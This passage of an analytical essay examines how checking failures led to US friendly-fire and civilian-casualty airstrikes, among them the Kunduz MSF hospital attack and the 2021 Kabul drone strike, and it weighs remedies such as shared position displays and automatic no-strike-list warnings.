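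The default is reasonable because a soldier who switches on a positioning receiver usually wants to know where he is. But friendly and enemy coordinates look much the same. *Air Weapons* (2002), from the military news site StrategyPage, adds that a few minutes earlier the controller had calculated the same target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the B-52. If that is right, he expected unfamiliar figures on the screen and had one less reason to suspect them.

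A readback could not have caught the mistake, and the bomber crew did not need to look at the hill. They were at high altitude, and the bomb steered itself to the coordinates, normally landing within 13 metres of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*. The receiver, the radio and the bomb all seem to have worked as designed.

Comparing the target's position with that of the nearest friendly troops should have stopped the attack. Military officials told The Christian Science Monitor that friendly forces should be at least a quarter of a mile from so large a bomb, but the controller had sent his own position as the target. Anyone who plotted the coordinates on a map with the clinic marked on it would have seen the problem. The Los Angeles Times account does not make clear whether the crew had the clinic's location. If they didn't, only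 people on the ground could have made the comparison, and the controller was the only one there certain to know which coordinates he had sent, so the check depended on him noticing his own mistake.

The number of dead is still in doubt. *Defense Department Report, December 5* records that Pentagon officials said that day that the bomb had killed three American soldiers and five Afghans, and had exploded about 100 metres from the troops. A Pentagon spokeswoman soon raised the Afghan toll to six. One of Karzai's bodyguards and Karzai's brother both put it at about 25. A spokesman for Central Command, which ran the war, told the Los Angeles Times that he had no reason to challenge them and no good numbers of his own. In its later account, the newspaper also contradicted the reported distance of 100 metres, saying that the bomb landed at the Afghan fighters' feet.

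### Zabul province, 9 June 2014

The main source for the second strike is U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), written by a team under Major General Jeffrey Harrigian. A Special Forces team, other American soldiers and Afghan troops had spent the day searching a valley before an election, in temperatures above 100°F. After 19:00 they came down from the high ground and gathered near three landing zones to wait for helicopters. The ground commander and the controller were together at one of them. A B-1B bomber circled about 12,000 feet above the ground.

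At 19:49 the controller told the crew that one group, on low ground more than a kilometre from him, was under fire, and gave them its updated location. Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, who was in charge there, thought it was too dangerous to stay on the low ground and sent some of his men up a nearby ridge. One turned back because his radio battery was dead. Another had a radio that could not transmit, so McDonald sent a third man up to pass messages. Five soldiers reached the top and began firing at the Taliban, and McDonald later joined them. Someone outside the group, whose name is redacted, heard over the team's radio that the group had split, but the news never properly reached the people arranging the air attack.

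The controller told the crew that the enemy was 500 metres from McDonald's group, on a bearing of 230 degrees. The crew looked there and found nothing. They then reported muzzle flashes on the ridge, 150 metres from the group on a bearing of 300 degrees. Those two points are about 470 metres apart, but the controller accepted the flashes, which came from McDonald's men, as enemy fire.

He accepted them because American troops in the valley carried infrared strobes, small flashing lights that the naked eye can't see. He told the crew that anybody on the ridge without one was an enemy. At 20:00 he asked whether their sensor showed any strobes, and they said it did not.

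### A sensor that could not see the strobes

The crew were using a Sniper pod, a camera unit mounted on the aircraft. According to U.S. Central Command, the pod could detect infrared markers only at wavelengths between 3.3 and 5.0 micrometres. The strobes shine at 0.81 to 0.91 micrometres, just beyond visible red light, so the pod could not have shown them. One of the pilots was also searching through night-vision goggles, which do show strobes, but only out to about 7,000 metres, and the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away. The two negative results seemed to support each other, but the crew would have got both whoever was on the ridge.

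Harrigian's team found that all four crew members, other Air Force aviators, controllers and many ground units wrongly believed that the pod could detect strobes, and that neither the crew's courses nor the recommended manuals covered the question. The pod had a strong reputation. The Air Force had fitted it after an urgent request in 2006, and Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014) says it let the B-1 identify targets without help from other aircraft or troops on the ground. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* reports that the crew assured the controller that they could identify the strobes. Minutes after the bombs fell, when word was already spreading that they had landed close to friendly troops, the controller asked whether the sensor could pick up strobes and was again told that it could.

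A simple test could have exposed the false belief. At 19:51 the crew had pointed the pod at McDonald's group in the low ground and seen its muzzle flashes. Everyone agreed that this position was American, and at least McDonald had a strobe. If the controller had asked whether the crew could see strobes there, they would have had to say no. It would then have been clear that the absence of strobes on the ridge was not evidence of who was there. The investigators do not propose this test in their released findings, and it is easier to think of afterwards, but it takes only one question over the radio and no knowledge of infrared wavelengths.

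On 21 June, twelve days after the strike, the military sent all aircrew a notice about what their equipment could do to identify friendly troops.

### The wrong position in the brief

The controller gave the crew the nine-line brief at 20:01. He told them that the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target, but the last position he had passed for McDonald's group was about 140 metres southeast of it. He later called this a mistake.

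The crew had enough information to spot the error. The group's earlier position was still on the pod's screen, and the crew had drawn a circle of 140 metres around it to judge the danger from the bombs. But they sketched the new positions on a card instead of entering them in their mapping software, and nobody asked how the troops had moved so far in the middle of a firefight. At 20:07 a crew member asked the controller to confirm that friendly troops were still 300 metres west. The controller confirmed it and added that the troops had their strobes on. Harrigian inferred that the airman had sensed something wrong, but the airman's question repeated the wrong position, and he asked the controller who had supplied it.

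Comparing the target's position with that of the nearest friendly troops should again have stopped the attack, and in 2014 two people already had the figures to do it. If either had insisted on an explanation for the difference between 300 metres west and 140 metres southeast, the controller would probably have called McDonald's group and learned that some of the men were on the ridge. The correct distance would also have brought in the ground commander, whose initials were required to accept the risk of a "danger close" attack, defined as one within 300 metres of friendly troops, but nobody declared this attack danger close.

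The commander had already approved the strike in self-defence, which the rules of engagement let him do on his own authority. He, the team sergeant and the controller were all responsible for tracking where his soldiers were, but investigators found no evidence that any of them had marked the target or the group's latest position on a map. The controller had come without a GPS receiver, a detailed map or a computer with mapping software. He had made a pocket map booklet for the operation, but the position of McDonald's group fell across two of its pages.

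His video of the ridge came from the bomber's pod, so he was looking at the same picture as the crew and could not use it as an independent check on what they saw.

There was time to find the mistake, because the bombs didn't land until 20:21, about 20 minutes after the brief. The crew abandoned the first two attack runs because of errors in setting up the weapons, and the third because they couldn't reach the controller for clearance. A second aircraft began relaying messages, and its crew read back the friendly position as 300 metres west, so both crews now had the wrong position. On the fourth run, the controller's clearance came through the relay, and two 500-pound bombs killed all six men on the ridge.

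### What the investigators blamed

Harrigian concluded that the deaths were avoidable and that everyone who helped arrange the attack shared responsibility for doing it safely. He thought repeated reports of "effective fire" had created a false sense of urgency, and it was unclear to him whether the troops were still under such fire when the bombs fell. Two soldiers from the operation called this an unfair description by someone who had not been there, in a 2017 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. They may well be right about what it was like in the valley. But the delays gave the crew and the controller about 20 minutes to recheck the positions, and they did not use that time except to ask the question at 20:07.

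U.S. Central Command found that the ground commander reasonably believed that his troops were under attack and that two bombs were a proportionate response. But it also found that he lacked "reasonable certainty" that the target on the ridge was the enemy, because he relied mainly on the pod and did not plot the location or compare it with earlier reports.

The Air Force returned the four crew members to flight duty, and by April 2015 nobody directly involved had lost his post or faced criminal charges, according to The Washington Times (2015). The argument over the Sniper pod continued after that, with *60 Minutes* asking whether it was the real cause and airmen defending it in *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018).

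Human error and the pod's limits both contributed to the strike. The crew's false belief that the pod could detect strobes would have done no harm that night if the controller had known where McDonald's men were. If the crew had known the pod's limits, they would have told him that they couldn't check for strobes, and he would have lost his best reason for thinking the men on the ridge were Taliban. It is fair to hold the individuals responsible for not comparing two positions, but harder to blame them for a belief about the pod that their courses and manuals had never corrected and that much of the force shared.

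### Would a shared display of positions have prevented them?

The obvious remedy is to give every unit a device that reports its location, and to show those locations to both the controller and the aircrew. The controller could see them on the same tablet he uses to request a strike.

For 2014 the claim is plausible. A marker on the ridge where the bomber was aiming would have contradicted the controller's brief and the missing strobes at once. But the men on the ridge would have needed their own device. Before he climbed, McDonald took the strobe off his helmet and left it on a pack in the low ground to mark that position as friendly, and a single tracker for the whole group might easily have stayed there too. The device would also have needed a working battery and a connection, on a night when radios failed and the controller and crew missed at least 12 calls. Someone would also have had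 to look at the marker. The controller had left his mapping computer behind, and the crew already had one correct friendly position on a screen but accepted a spoken one that contradicted it.

If the positions had been out of date, the display could have made things worse. An empty ridge on the screen would have looked like further proof that no Americans were there, just as the absence of strobes did.

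In 2001 the receiver displayed accurate coordinates, but they were for the controller's own position. A digital link would have sent the same coordinates to the B-52. The controller trusted the number on a screen, which is close to automation bias, although the receiver had made no recommendation. A shared display could still have helped if it showed the command post and a person or program compared the target's position with it. Software could have caught the error even if the controller's receiver had supplied both positions, because the distance between them was zero. An airman with a paper map could also have caught it if somebody had told him where the clinic was.

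Comparing a target's location with friendly positions fails if the location is wrong but plausible. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, investigated an attack by Apache helicopters on two American armoured vehicles in the Gulf War, on 17 February 1991. The officer leading the helicopters had read the wrong coordinate from his navigation system. That coordinate put the vehicles north of the friendly line, exactly where ground forces had reported an enemy sighting, and the ground commander relied on it when he authorised the attack. Even a perfect display of every American vehicle would have shown him no friendly marker at that spot.

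## The attack on the Kunduz hospital, 2015

Shortly after two in the morning on 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130, a gunship that circles its target and fires from one side, began shooting at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, firing 211 rounds in half an hour. The hospital was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), which counts 42 dead, 14 of them its own staff. The crew had correct coordinates for their intended target, a building about 400 metres away, but disregarded them because the hospital seemed to match a spoken description of the target. Nobody checked the hospital's position against the no-strike list, which had included it for almost a year.

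Most of the public evidence comes from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), by a team under Major General William Hickman. Officials redacted nearly all the clock times in the hour before the attack, so the order of events is clearer than their exact timing. MSF (2015) published its own review a month after the attack, using staff interviews, photographs and phone records.

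### How the crew came to watch the wrong building

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September. Two nights later, American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and took over the police chief's compound. They expected to stay for a day, but a relief force of 500 Afghans never arrived. On the evening of 2 October the troops were still there, after almost four days of fighting with little rest. The aircraft supporting them had used all its ammunition, so headquarters sent the AC-130 up 69 minutes early.

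Because of the early launch, the crew left without their usual briefing or a chart of protected sites. They had the troops' location, call sign and radio frequency. At 18:47 an officer at headquarters emailed them updated files that included the hospital's location, but the files had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Headquarters did not check that the crew had received them and did not read the information out over the radio, which still worked. Without the data link, headquarters also could not watch the gunship's video. At 22:20 the crew moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and at that distance their sensors located points on the ground less accurately.

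An Afghan special unit was planning to raid a building that belonged to Afghanistan's intelligence service, about 500 metres from the police compound. Around 01:00 the American controller passed the building's coordinates to the crew, who read them back correctly. But the aircraft was so far away that its camera pointed at a field 329 metres west of the building. The crew searched for something that looked more like a target and found a large compound, the hospital, about 300 metres southwest of the field. The navigator told the controller about the mismatch and asked if the compound was the objective. The controller is supposed to have asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans. The answer, yes, came back 15 seconds later. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see the intelligence building, and they did not tell the crew.

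The aircraft later moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The television camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the right building. He told the others that it looked like a "county prison with cells" and that he wanted to be sure of the compound before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator acknowledged him but told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was no longer true, and asked for a better description.

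The controller passed on the description the Afghans had given the ground commander: an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Hickman's team remarked that this description fitted a typical Afghan urban area. The crew saw a covered gate on the north side of the hospital and none on the north side of the intelligence building, so they decided the hospital was the target. One crew member wrote afterwards that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound. The B-1B crew in 2014 had also accepted a spoken position over a correct one on their own screen.

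### From nine people to a clearance

The crew reported nine people in the hospital compound. The controller answered at once that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. He later asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan raid. When they asked what this meant, he said the ground commander wanted to "destroy targets of all opportunity" that might get in the Afghans' way. The camera operator complained to his colleagues that this was very vague. The controller, who was on his first deployment as a controller, never gave the crew a nine-line brief.

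The ground commander told investigators that he had heard heavy gunfire from the west and believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down near the intelligence building. An Afghan officer had also called and asked him to "strike now". But the convoy was about nine kilometres from the building, beside the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship's crew could see this, because they had been tracking the convoy and reporting its position to the ground commander. Hickman's team found his account implausible.

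| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The controller relays the ground commander's order to attack and gives self-defence as the justification |
| 02:07 | The crew radio the coordinates of the hospital to headquarters as their target; nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 | MSF telephones the special operations headquarters to report an air attack on the hospital |
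| After 02:19 | Headquarters gets the target's coordinates from the crew, then asks whether they have hit the trauma centre "to the south"; the crew say no |
| 02:25 or 02:33 | Headquarters realises that the target is the hospital (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gives both times) |
| 02:37 | The crew fire their last round at the hospital |
| 02:38 | The controller orders a ceasefire |

Nineteen minutes passed between MSF's call and the ceasefire. For part of that time, headquarters knew the gunship was firing but thought its target was somewhere north of the hospital. The staff also wrongly believed that the Afghan raid's objective was a prison in the south of the city, and had a drone watching the prison. Once they understood what was happening, they telephoned the ground commander, who told the controller, who told the crew. Headquarters had been talking to the crew directly a few minutes earlier,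 but according to the investigators' timeline it never ordered a ceasefire itself.

MSF estimated that the attack lasted about an hour, twice the American figure. The American figure comes from the aircraft's recordings, which are probably better evidence of when its guns were firing.

### Approvals that existed on paper

Later that morning, an officer in the gunship's chain of command reviewed its recording with a military lawyer. The officer believed the strike had followed procedure because the crew had confirmed the target and obtained the ground commander's intent and authorisation. The recording includes all of those exchanges, but there was very little basis for any of them.

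The ground force submitted the plan for retaking the city on 30 September, and staff and lawyers at two headquarters reviewed it. They had access to the no-strike list but did not consult it, and the approval process did not require them to. No plan specifically covered the night of 2 October.

The ground commander had authority to order strikes in self-defence, which included defending certain Afghan units. Only the senior commander in Afghanistan could approve an attack to prepare the way for a raid. "Soften the target" describes a preparatory attack, but the controller gave self-defence as the justification. The crew asked which rule applied and accepted the answer, although they could see that the convoy was not under attack.

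The crew based positive identification on the controller's statement that the Taliban held the compound, but he was repeating what Afghan forces had said about a different building. Correlation consisted of two confirmations from the controller, who could see neither building. The first was his answer after 15 seconds, and the second, just before the attack, was that the target was T-shaped. The final clearance was explicit and came from the right person.

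Only the checks on transmission worked. The crew read back the coordinates correctly, and the ground commander's initials and the rule of engagement reached them as he intended. These checks could have been passed for any building in the city, because they did not test whether the crew was targeting the right one.

### Failures of lookup and failures of judgement

Several people could have looked up the hospital's location. Staff had added it to the no-strike list on 28 October 2014. On 29 September 2015, MSF sent the coordinates of its four sites in Kunduz to the American-led headquarters in Kabul, and at least 35 people received them by email. The ground commander admitted that he might have received the hospital's location during the fighting, but he had no record of protected sites with him. The crew never asked headquarters for the list. From 01:00 until 02:07, only the crew knew the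 coordinates of the building they were watching, so nobody else could check whether it was on the list.

It was poor judgement to decide that the people in the compound were hostile. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan describes the nine people as doing ordinary, innocuous things, and the crew saw no weapons. One crew member remarked that people did not normally move around the city at that hour, which may have made the movement look suspicious, but a hospital is one of the few buildings where people are up at two in the morning. The building was also brightly lit, which would have been unlikely if it held fighters who could hear a gunship overhead.

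MSF staff had put two MSF flags on the roof that afternoon, but there was no red cross or red crescent. The investigators thought either emblem might have prevented the attack. They did not treat the absence of one as an excuse, because the ground commander and the aircraft commander both had a duty to find out what the building was.

More intelligence would not necessarily have helped. On 30 September, 65 of the hospital's 130 patients were Taliban fighters, and American intelligence had reported that senior Taliban figures had visited. None of the reports confirmed that anyone was using the hospital as a command post, a weapons store or a base, and fighters too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets. The crew knew none of this, and if they had seen the reports of Taliban in the building without being told that it was a hospital, they would probably have been more confident in attacking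 it.

The two kinds of failure also had different consequences. If the lookup had succeeded, the crew would have spared the hospital but might then have fired on the intelligence building, an attack that would still have broken the rules of engagement. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* calls that building "insurgent-controlled", but Hickman's team found that nobody had confirmed this or checked for civilians inside, and that it was unreasonable to consider either building a lawful target.

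### What an automatic warning would have needed

Software on the gunship could have compared the aim point with the no-strike list and warned the crew of a match. The comparison is simple, and software can make it even when people are tired after four days of fighting or forget to ask. Whether the warning would have worked depends on the list, the data link, the aim point and what happened after it was given.

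The no-strike list was good enough to protect the trauma centre. One military database called it "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", so a person searching for MSF might have missed it, but software comparing positions would have found it. Staff did not add MSF's other three sites to the list until 23 October, more than three weeks after MSF had sent their locations. Until then, software would have given no warning for those sites, and the lack of a warning could have misled a crew, as the lack of strobes did in 2014. Records can also go out of date, as they had before the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

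Software that checked the no-strike list over the data link would have stopped working at 21:09. A copy loaded before take-off would have worked without the link, and even one ten months old would have included the hospital. But nobody had loaded a copy, and the aircraft's systems held none of the no-strike data for Kunduz. The software would also have needed to warn the crew when it had no data.

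The software would also have had to check the location the crew were aiming at. The controller had sent coordinates for the intelligence building, so software that checked only his request would have checked that building instead of the hospital. The crew's aim point was available, because one of them had entered the hospital's position in the fire-control system when they first settled on it, well before the attack. Alternatively, the software could have warned of any protected site within 500 metres of the requested target. That would have flagged the hospital from either set of coordinates, but in a dense city it might produce a warning for most targets, and crews would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

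Somebody would then have had to stop the attack. MSF's call made it clear to headquarters that an aircraft was attacking the hospital, but headquarters first asked questions while the crew kept firing. A warning at headquarters might have led to the same questions. A better rule would be that a match with the list stops the attack until a named commander decides otherwise. The controller or the crew could apply this rule as easily as they apply any other abort.

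A rule like this can dangerously delay support for troops when enemy fighters really are using a protected building. On 29 September, insurgents were occupying Kunduz's provincial hospital, which was separate from MSF's, and troops under fire from there could not have waited long for a senior officer. On the night of the attack, though, waiting would have done very little harm, because the gunship had recently refuelled and nobody was attacking the convoy. The investigators state that "this was not a time-sensitive target".

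A warning before 02:08 would probably at least have led to a call to headquarters, which had the list. The crew had been asking for clarification all night, and the word "hospital" is harder to dismiss than a camera pointing at the wrong compound. They might still have dismissed the warning, as they did the correct coordinates.

Simpler checks that needed no new software could also have exposed the mistake. If the controller had asked how far the compound was from the police station, he would have learned that it was about 930 metres away, while the building he meant was only about 500 metres away. Staff at headquarters could also have found the mistake if the crew had read out the compound's coordinates an hour earlier and somebody had plotted them.

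The military's first remedy was administrative. By 28 October, two headquarters had made the no-strike list part of the approval process for plans. This should help put protected sites on crews' charts, but it would not by itself have caught the mistake at Kunduz, because no plan had named MSF's hospital as a target.

### The discipline, and who investigated

According to U.S. Central Command, investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant action. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, dealt with 12 of them through measures that included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. He also forwarded the cases of five people who had returned to the United States, one of whom he had already removed from command. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command,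 took action against four of the five, with letters of reprimand or admonishment and reviews of three aircrew members' flight certification. The fifth received a written reprimand from another commander and had to requalify for his job.

These were all administrative measures. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, but it is a mild penalty for 42 deaths. The commanders said they chose these measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. Votel also cited the stress of combat, Garamone reported in *Centcom Commander* (2016).

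Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, which includes a duty to take precautions before an attack, but he did not call the failures a war crime. U.S. Central Command said the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". KPBS (2016) noted that MSF had argued the opposite. Christopher Stokes, the charity's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but added that MSF had no view from the cockpit and did not know why it had happened. The cockpit recording supports the American account of intent, because the crew repeatedly call the compound a prison when talking among themselves.

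On 7 October 2015, MSF called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates alleged violations of the laws of war, because it did not want the military to investigate itself. The commission was willing, but when MSF published its review in November, neither the American nor the Afghan government had consented. MSF also complained that it was given little access. It had a two-hour spoken briefing the day before the American report came out, and first read the report when the public did.

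U.S. Central Command answers that Campbell brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to provide an objective view. They had more than a dozen specialists and full access to classified information, and they interviewed over 65 witnesses. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, called their work "thorough and transparent" in his *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter on the Kunduz Investigation Report* (2016). The findings give some support to this, since Hickman's team rejected the ground commander's account, criticised every level of command and concluded that the attack had broken the rules of engagement. An outside body would also have struggled to get the cockpit recording.

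The generals came from outside Afghanistan, but they belonged to Central Command and its army component, so they were still in the chain of command. Campbell appointed them and could accept or reject their findings. He approved their answers to the questions he had set, but rejected most of their general findings and replaced their recommendations with his own. He said the rejected material did not concern the direct cause of the attack, but much of it is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge whether he was right.

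Campbell was also involved in the events. On 30 September he held a video conference with commanders and asked pointedly what they were doing to retake Kunduz. He gave the American officers no direct orders, but one of them, whose name is redacted, came away believing that failure was not an option. It is hard to see how Campbell could fairly decide whether pressure from above had contributed to the attack. The investigation is persuasive about what happened in the cockpit, where investigators could check the witnesses' accounts against a recording. MSF's objection is strongest on the responsibility of senior commanders.

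## Strikes approved as self-defence at Baghuz in 2019 and Kabul in 2021

Calling the Kunduz attack self-defence let the ground commander approve it himself. American forces also cited self-defence when they approved two other strikes that killed civilians, at Baghuz in eastern Syria on 18 March 2019 and in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The Kabul strike, a drone attack on a parked car, was not close air support, because no friendly troops were near the car, but the people who approved it believed they had only minutes to act.

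### How a claim of self-defence shortens approval

There is a good reason to let a commander close to events approve such strikes: the enemy's attack might be over before he could find a general in another country, explain the situation and get an answer. At Baghuz, according to the military, Islamic State fighters had already caused 30 casualties among America's Syrian allies and were threatening to overrun them. In Kabul, the car was three kilometres, or about four and a half minutes' drive at 40 kilometres an hour, from an airport where soldiers were still evacuating civilians.

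The self-defence label affects how much certainty a strike requires, as well as the rank of the person who approves it. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the rules for the Kabul strike at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The commander of the strike cell, the team that directed the attack, held engagement authority, and the cell needed "reasonable certainty" about the threat. Many other American drone strikes reportedly require "near certainty" that the target is right and that no civilians will be harmed, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, an analysis by a former government official. McKenzie also said that there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what a person routinely does over days or weeks.

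Urgent strikes often go ahead without another check. In slower targeting, national intelligence agencies may vet a proposed target, which means testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind it. Vetting nominally takes ten days (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2021), so staff often have to skip it for dynamic targets. They must still validate every target against the commander's guidance and the law, but validation is of limited use if the intelligence is wrong.

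At Baghuz and in Kabul, the person who judged that a threat was imminent also decided how to respond. The rules in Kabul did not require the cell to consult anyone higher up, according to The Strategist's *Fighting assumptions*, so no one outside the cell scrutinised its interpretation of the intelligence.

A unit can also abuse this power. Talon Anvil was a secret American cell that directed strikes against Islamic State. According to an interview on the website of the radio station WVAS, its members thought the commander with authority over targets refused or delayed their requests too often, and they realised they could skip his review by claiming self-defence. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the incentive is obvious, because the people who want the strike also decide whether to call it self-defence. A headquarters could look for abuse afterwards by counting how many of a unit's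 strikes were claimed as self-defence and comparing a sample of those claims with the video.

### Two accounts of Baghuz

By March 2019, Islamic State was defending its last territory in Syria, a small area around Baghuz. On 18 March its fighters counter-attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a mostly Kurdish force that the United States supported, and the SDF asked for air support.

General Michael Garrett gave the Army's account in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022). The American ground force commander concluded that the fighters were attacking or meant to attack. He repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas, and he authorised the strikes under defensive rules of engagement that the president had approved. But civilians were within the blast radius. Garrett found that the commander, through no fault of his own, had relied on data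 that was not fully accurate, and that the law judges him on what he knew at the time. Garrett concluded that the commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement.

Garrett doesn't say in the summary who gave the confirmations. If they all came from the same partner force or the same camera, asking several times added little.

The New York Times had published a much darker account in November 2021. Dave Philipps, one of its reporters, described the findings in an interview for Schifrin and Sagalyn's *What we know about a 2019 U.S. airstrike in Syria*. While a secretive ground unit was calling in the strike, a separate Air Force drone was filming in high-definition colour. Staff watching in a command centre saw hardly any combat, but they did see a large group, apparently mostly women and children, sheltering on low ground. To their surprise, an F-15 then bombed the middle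 of the crowd, and when survivors stumbled away, the jets returned and killed them too. Philipps accepted that there may have been fighting nearby, though not in the immediate area.

The two accounts of the moments before the strike conflict less than they seem to. Garrett says that some information never reached the commander, and Philipps describes people watching a much better picture than the ground unit's report suggested. It is unclear from the published summary whether the commander lacked the colour video. In the orchard example, the observer could stop the attack because he was on the radio and knew that the aircraft was coming, whereas the staff watching Baghuz apparently did not know of the attack until they saw it.

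It is much harder to resolve the disagreement over how many people died and how many of them were civilians. The military's first investigation found that the bombs had killed four civilians and wounded eight. Garrett's review also counted four dead civilians, a woman and three children, but raised the number of wounded to 15, Middle East Eye reported. The review classified another 52 of the dead, including one child, as enemy fighters, for a total of 56 dead. Patja, Orpett and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering a Secret U.S. Airstrike in Syria*, report that Central Command had earlier given a figure of up to 80, and they think most of the dead were probably civilians. Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) gives the newspaper's own figure as 70 civilians.

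The two sides therefore disagree about how many people died and which of them were fighting. The military said that women and children fought in the Islamic State force, so nobody could classify the dead by age and sex alone. Garrett's team studied 29 hours of video, but his summary does not explain how the team identified 52 people as combatants. Readers cannot check that count without the full review, which CIVIC (2022), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, urged the Pentagon to publish.

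### Who investigated Baghuz

The military lawyer in the air operations centre was Dean Korsak, who years later compared autonomous weapons to landmines. Philipps says that Korsak reported a possible war crime and that his superiors repeatedly told him to drop it. Korsak then went to the Air Force's criminal investigators, who did nothing, and finally to the Pentagon's inspector general. According to Philipps, the only investigation was by the unit that had called in the strike.

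Garrett rejects the charge of concealment. He says that possible civilian casualties were reported immediately after the strikes and that a review began. He blames missed deadlines and administrative failures at several levels of command, and found no evidence that anybody intended to hide anything. But he also found that staff never completed the steps needed to close the case, so it did not appear in reports to Congress. The result was much the same as deliberate concealment, since the public did not hear about the strike until more than two years later.

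Garrett probably had better evidence than the newspaper about what the commander knew and intended, because he could use classified records and question the units involved. He is less convincing when he denies any inherent conflict in the way the military investigates civilian casualties, because a unit that reviews its own strike is likely to start with the beliefs that led to it. Garrett's appointment was also awkward. Army Times reported that he had led Army Central, the Army's command for the region, until ten days before the strike. That doesn't show he was biased, but the Pentagon could have avoided the question by choosing somebody else. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to VOA.

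### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack. McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the drone strike they received more than 60 reports, some conflicting, of imminent threats. Several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

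On the morning of the 29th, the strike cell in Qatar had as many as six drones watching a compound it associated with ISIS-K. A white Corolla pulled up there at 8:52. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American charity. Just Security's analyst points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan.

The table combines McKenzie's timeline with the later explanations from Just Security and from the Air Force inspector general's briefing, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

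| Time | What the drones showed | How the military interpreted it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A man at the compound hands over a bag | A computer bag, like the one the airport bomber used | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
| 9:35 | The car reaches a second compound, and the men go inside | Another stop on a suspicious route | The compound contained the charity's office |
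| 14:00–15:47 | Men load containers into the car | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home, where the supply was unreliable |
| 16:51 | A man approaches the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car and a large fireball follows | Explosives in the car had gone off | A propane tank behind the car had probably ignited |

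An official told Central Command's investigators that the way Ahmadi had "carefully" and "gingerly" loaded the car had counted against him. Airwars (2023), which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, found the remark in documents the military released. Full water containers are heavy and can spill, so people load them carefully too.

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. An observation should increase suspicion only if it is more likely from a guilty man than from an innocent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of Ahmadi being a bomber started at 1 to 50. If six later observations each seemed twice as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker, the odds would rise to 64 to 50, slightly better than even. If all six were equally likely from either man, the odds should stay at 1 to 50, however long the cell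 watched.

Chance probably helped mislead the cell. At 11:19, men unloaded bags and jugs from the car, and at about the same time a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. Sixty reports arrived in 36 hours, an average of one every 36 minutes. Because the driver was running errands all day, at least one report was quite likely to match something he did, even if he was innocent.

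The first mistake may have been about the house. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound but the cell had wrongly connected it to "that house and that car". McKenzie had said in September that the first compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K, because somebody fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later. Later New York Times reporting, which Just Security's analyst cites, suggests that the military still did not know where the plotters' building was. Even if McKenzie was right about the compound, a visitor who collected a bag there was not necessarily a bomber.

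### Two minutes in the courtyard

"This was not a rushed strike," McKenzie told reporters, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing he said that the cell "did not have the luxury of time". Both descriptions are partly true, because the cell had hours to study the car but only two minutes to study the courtyard where it attacked. The car arrived there at 16:51 and the missile hit at 16:53.

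McKenzie said the strike cell attacked when it did partly to protect civilians, because the car had stopped. The cell used a single Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car. These precautions would have made sense if the two men the cell reported seeing had been the only people in the courtyard.

Said found evidence of a child at the compound in video from two minutes before the launch. He later told The New York Times that two children and four adults were in view by nine seconds before the launch. But he thought the first sign was "100 percent not obvious", and Central Command's investigators noted that trees and an overhang had limited the view. Just Security's analyst considers Said's judgement remarkably generous. He asks why, after two decades of repeated complaints that such strikes killed children, nobody with the right training was specifically looking for them. The criticism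 is fair, and it suggests a simple remedy: assigning somebody to watch only for bystanders. That person wouldn't have to decide whether the car is dangerous, and would have less reason to concentrate on it.

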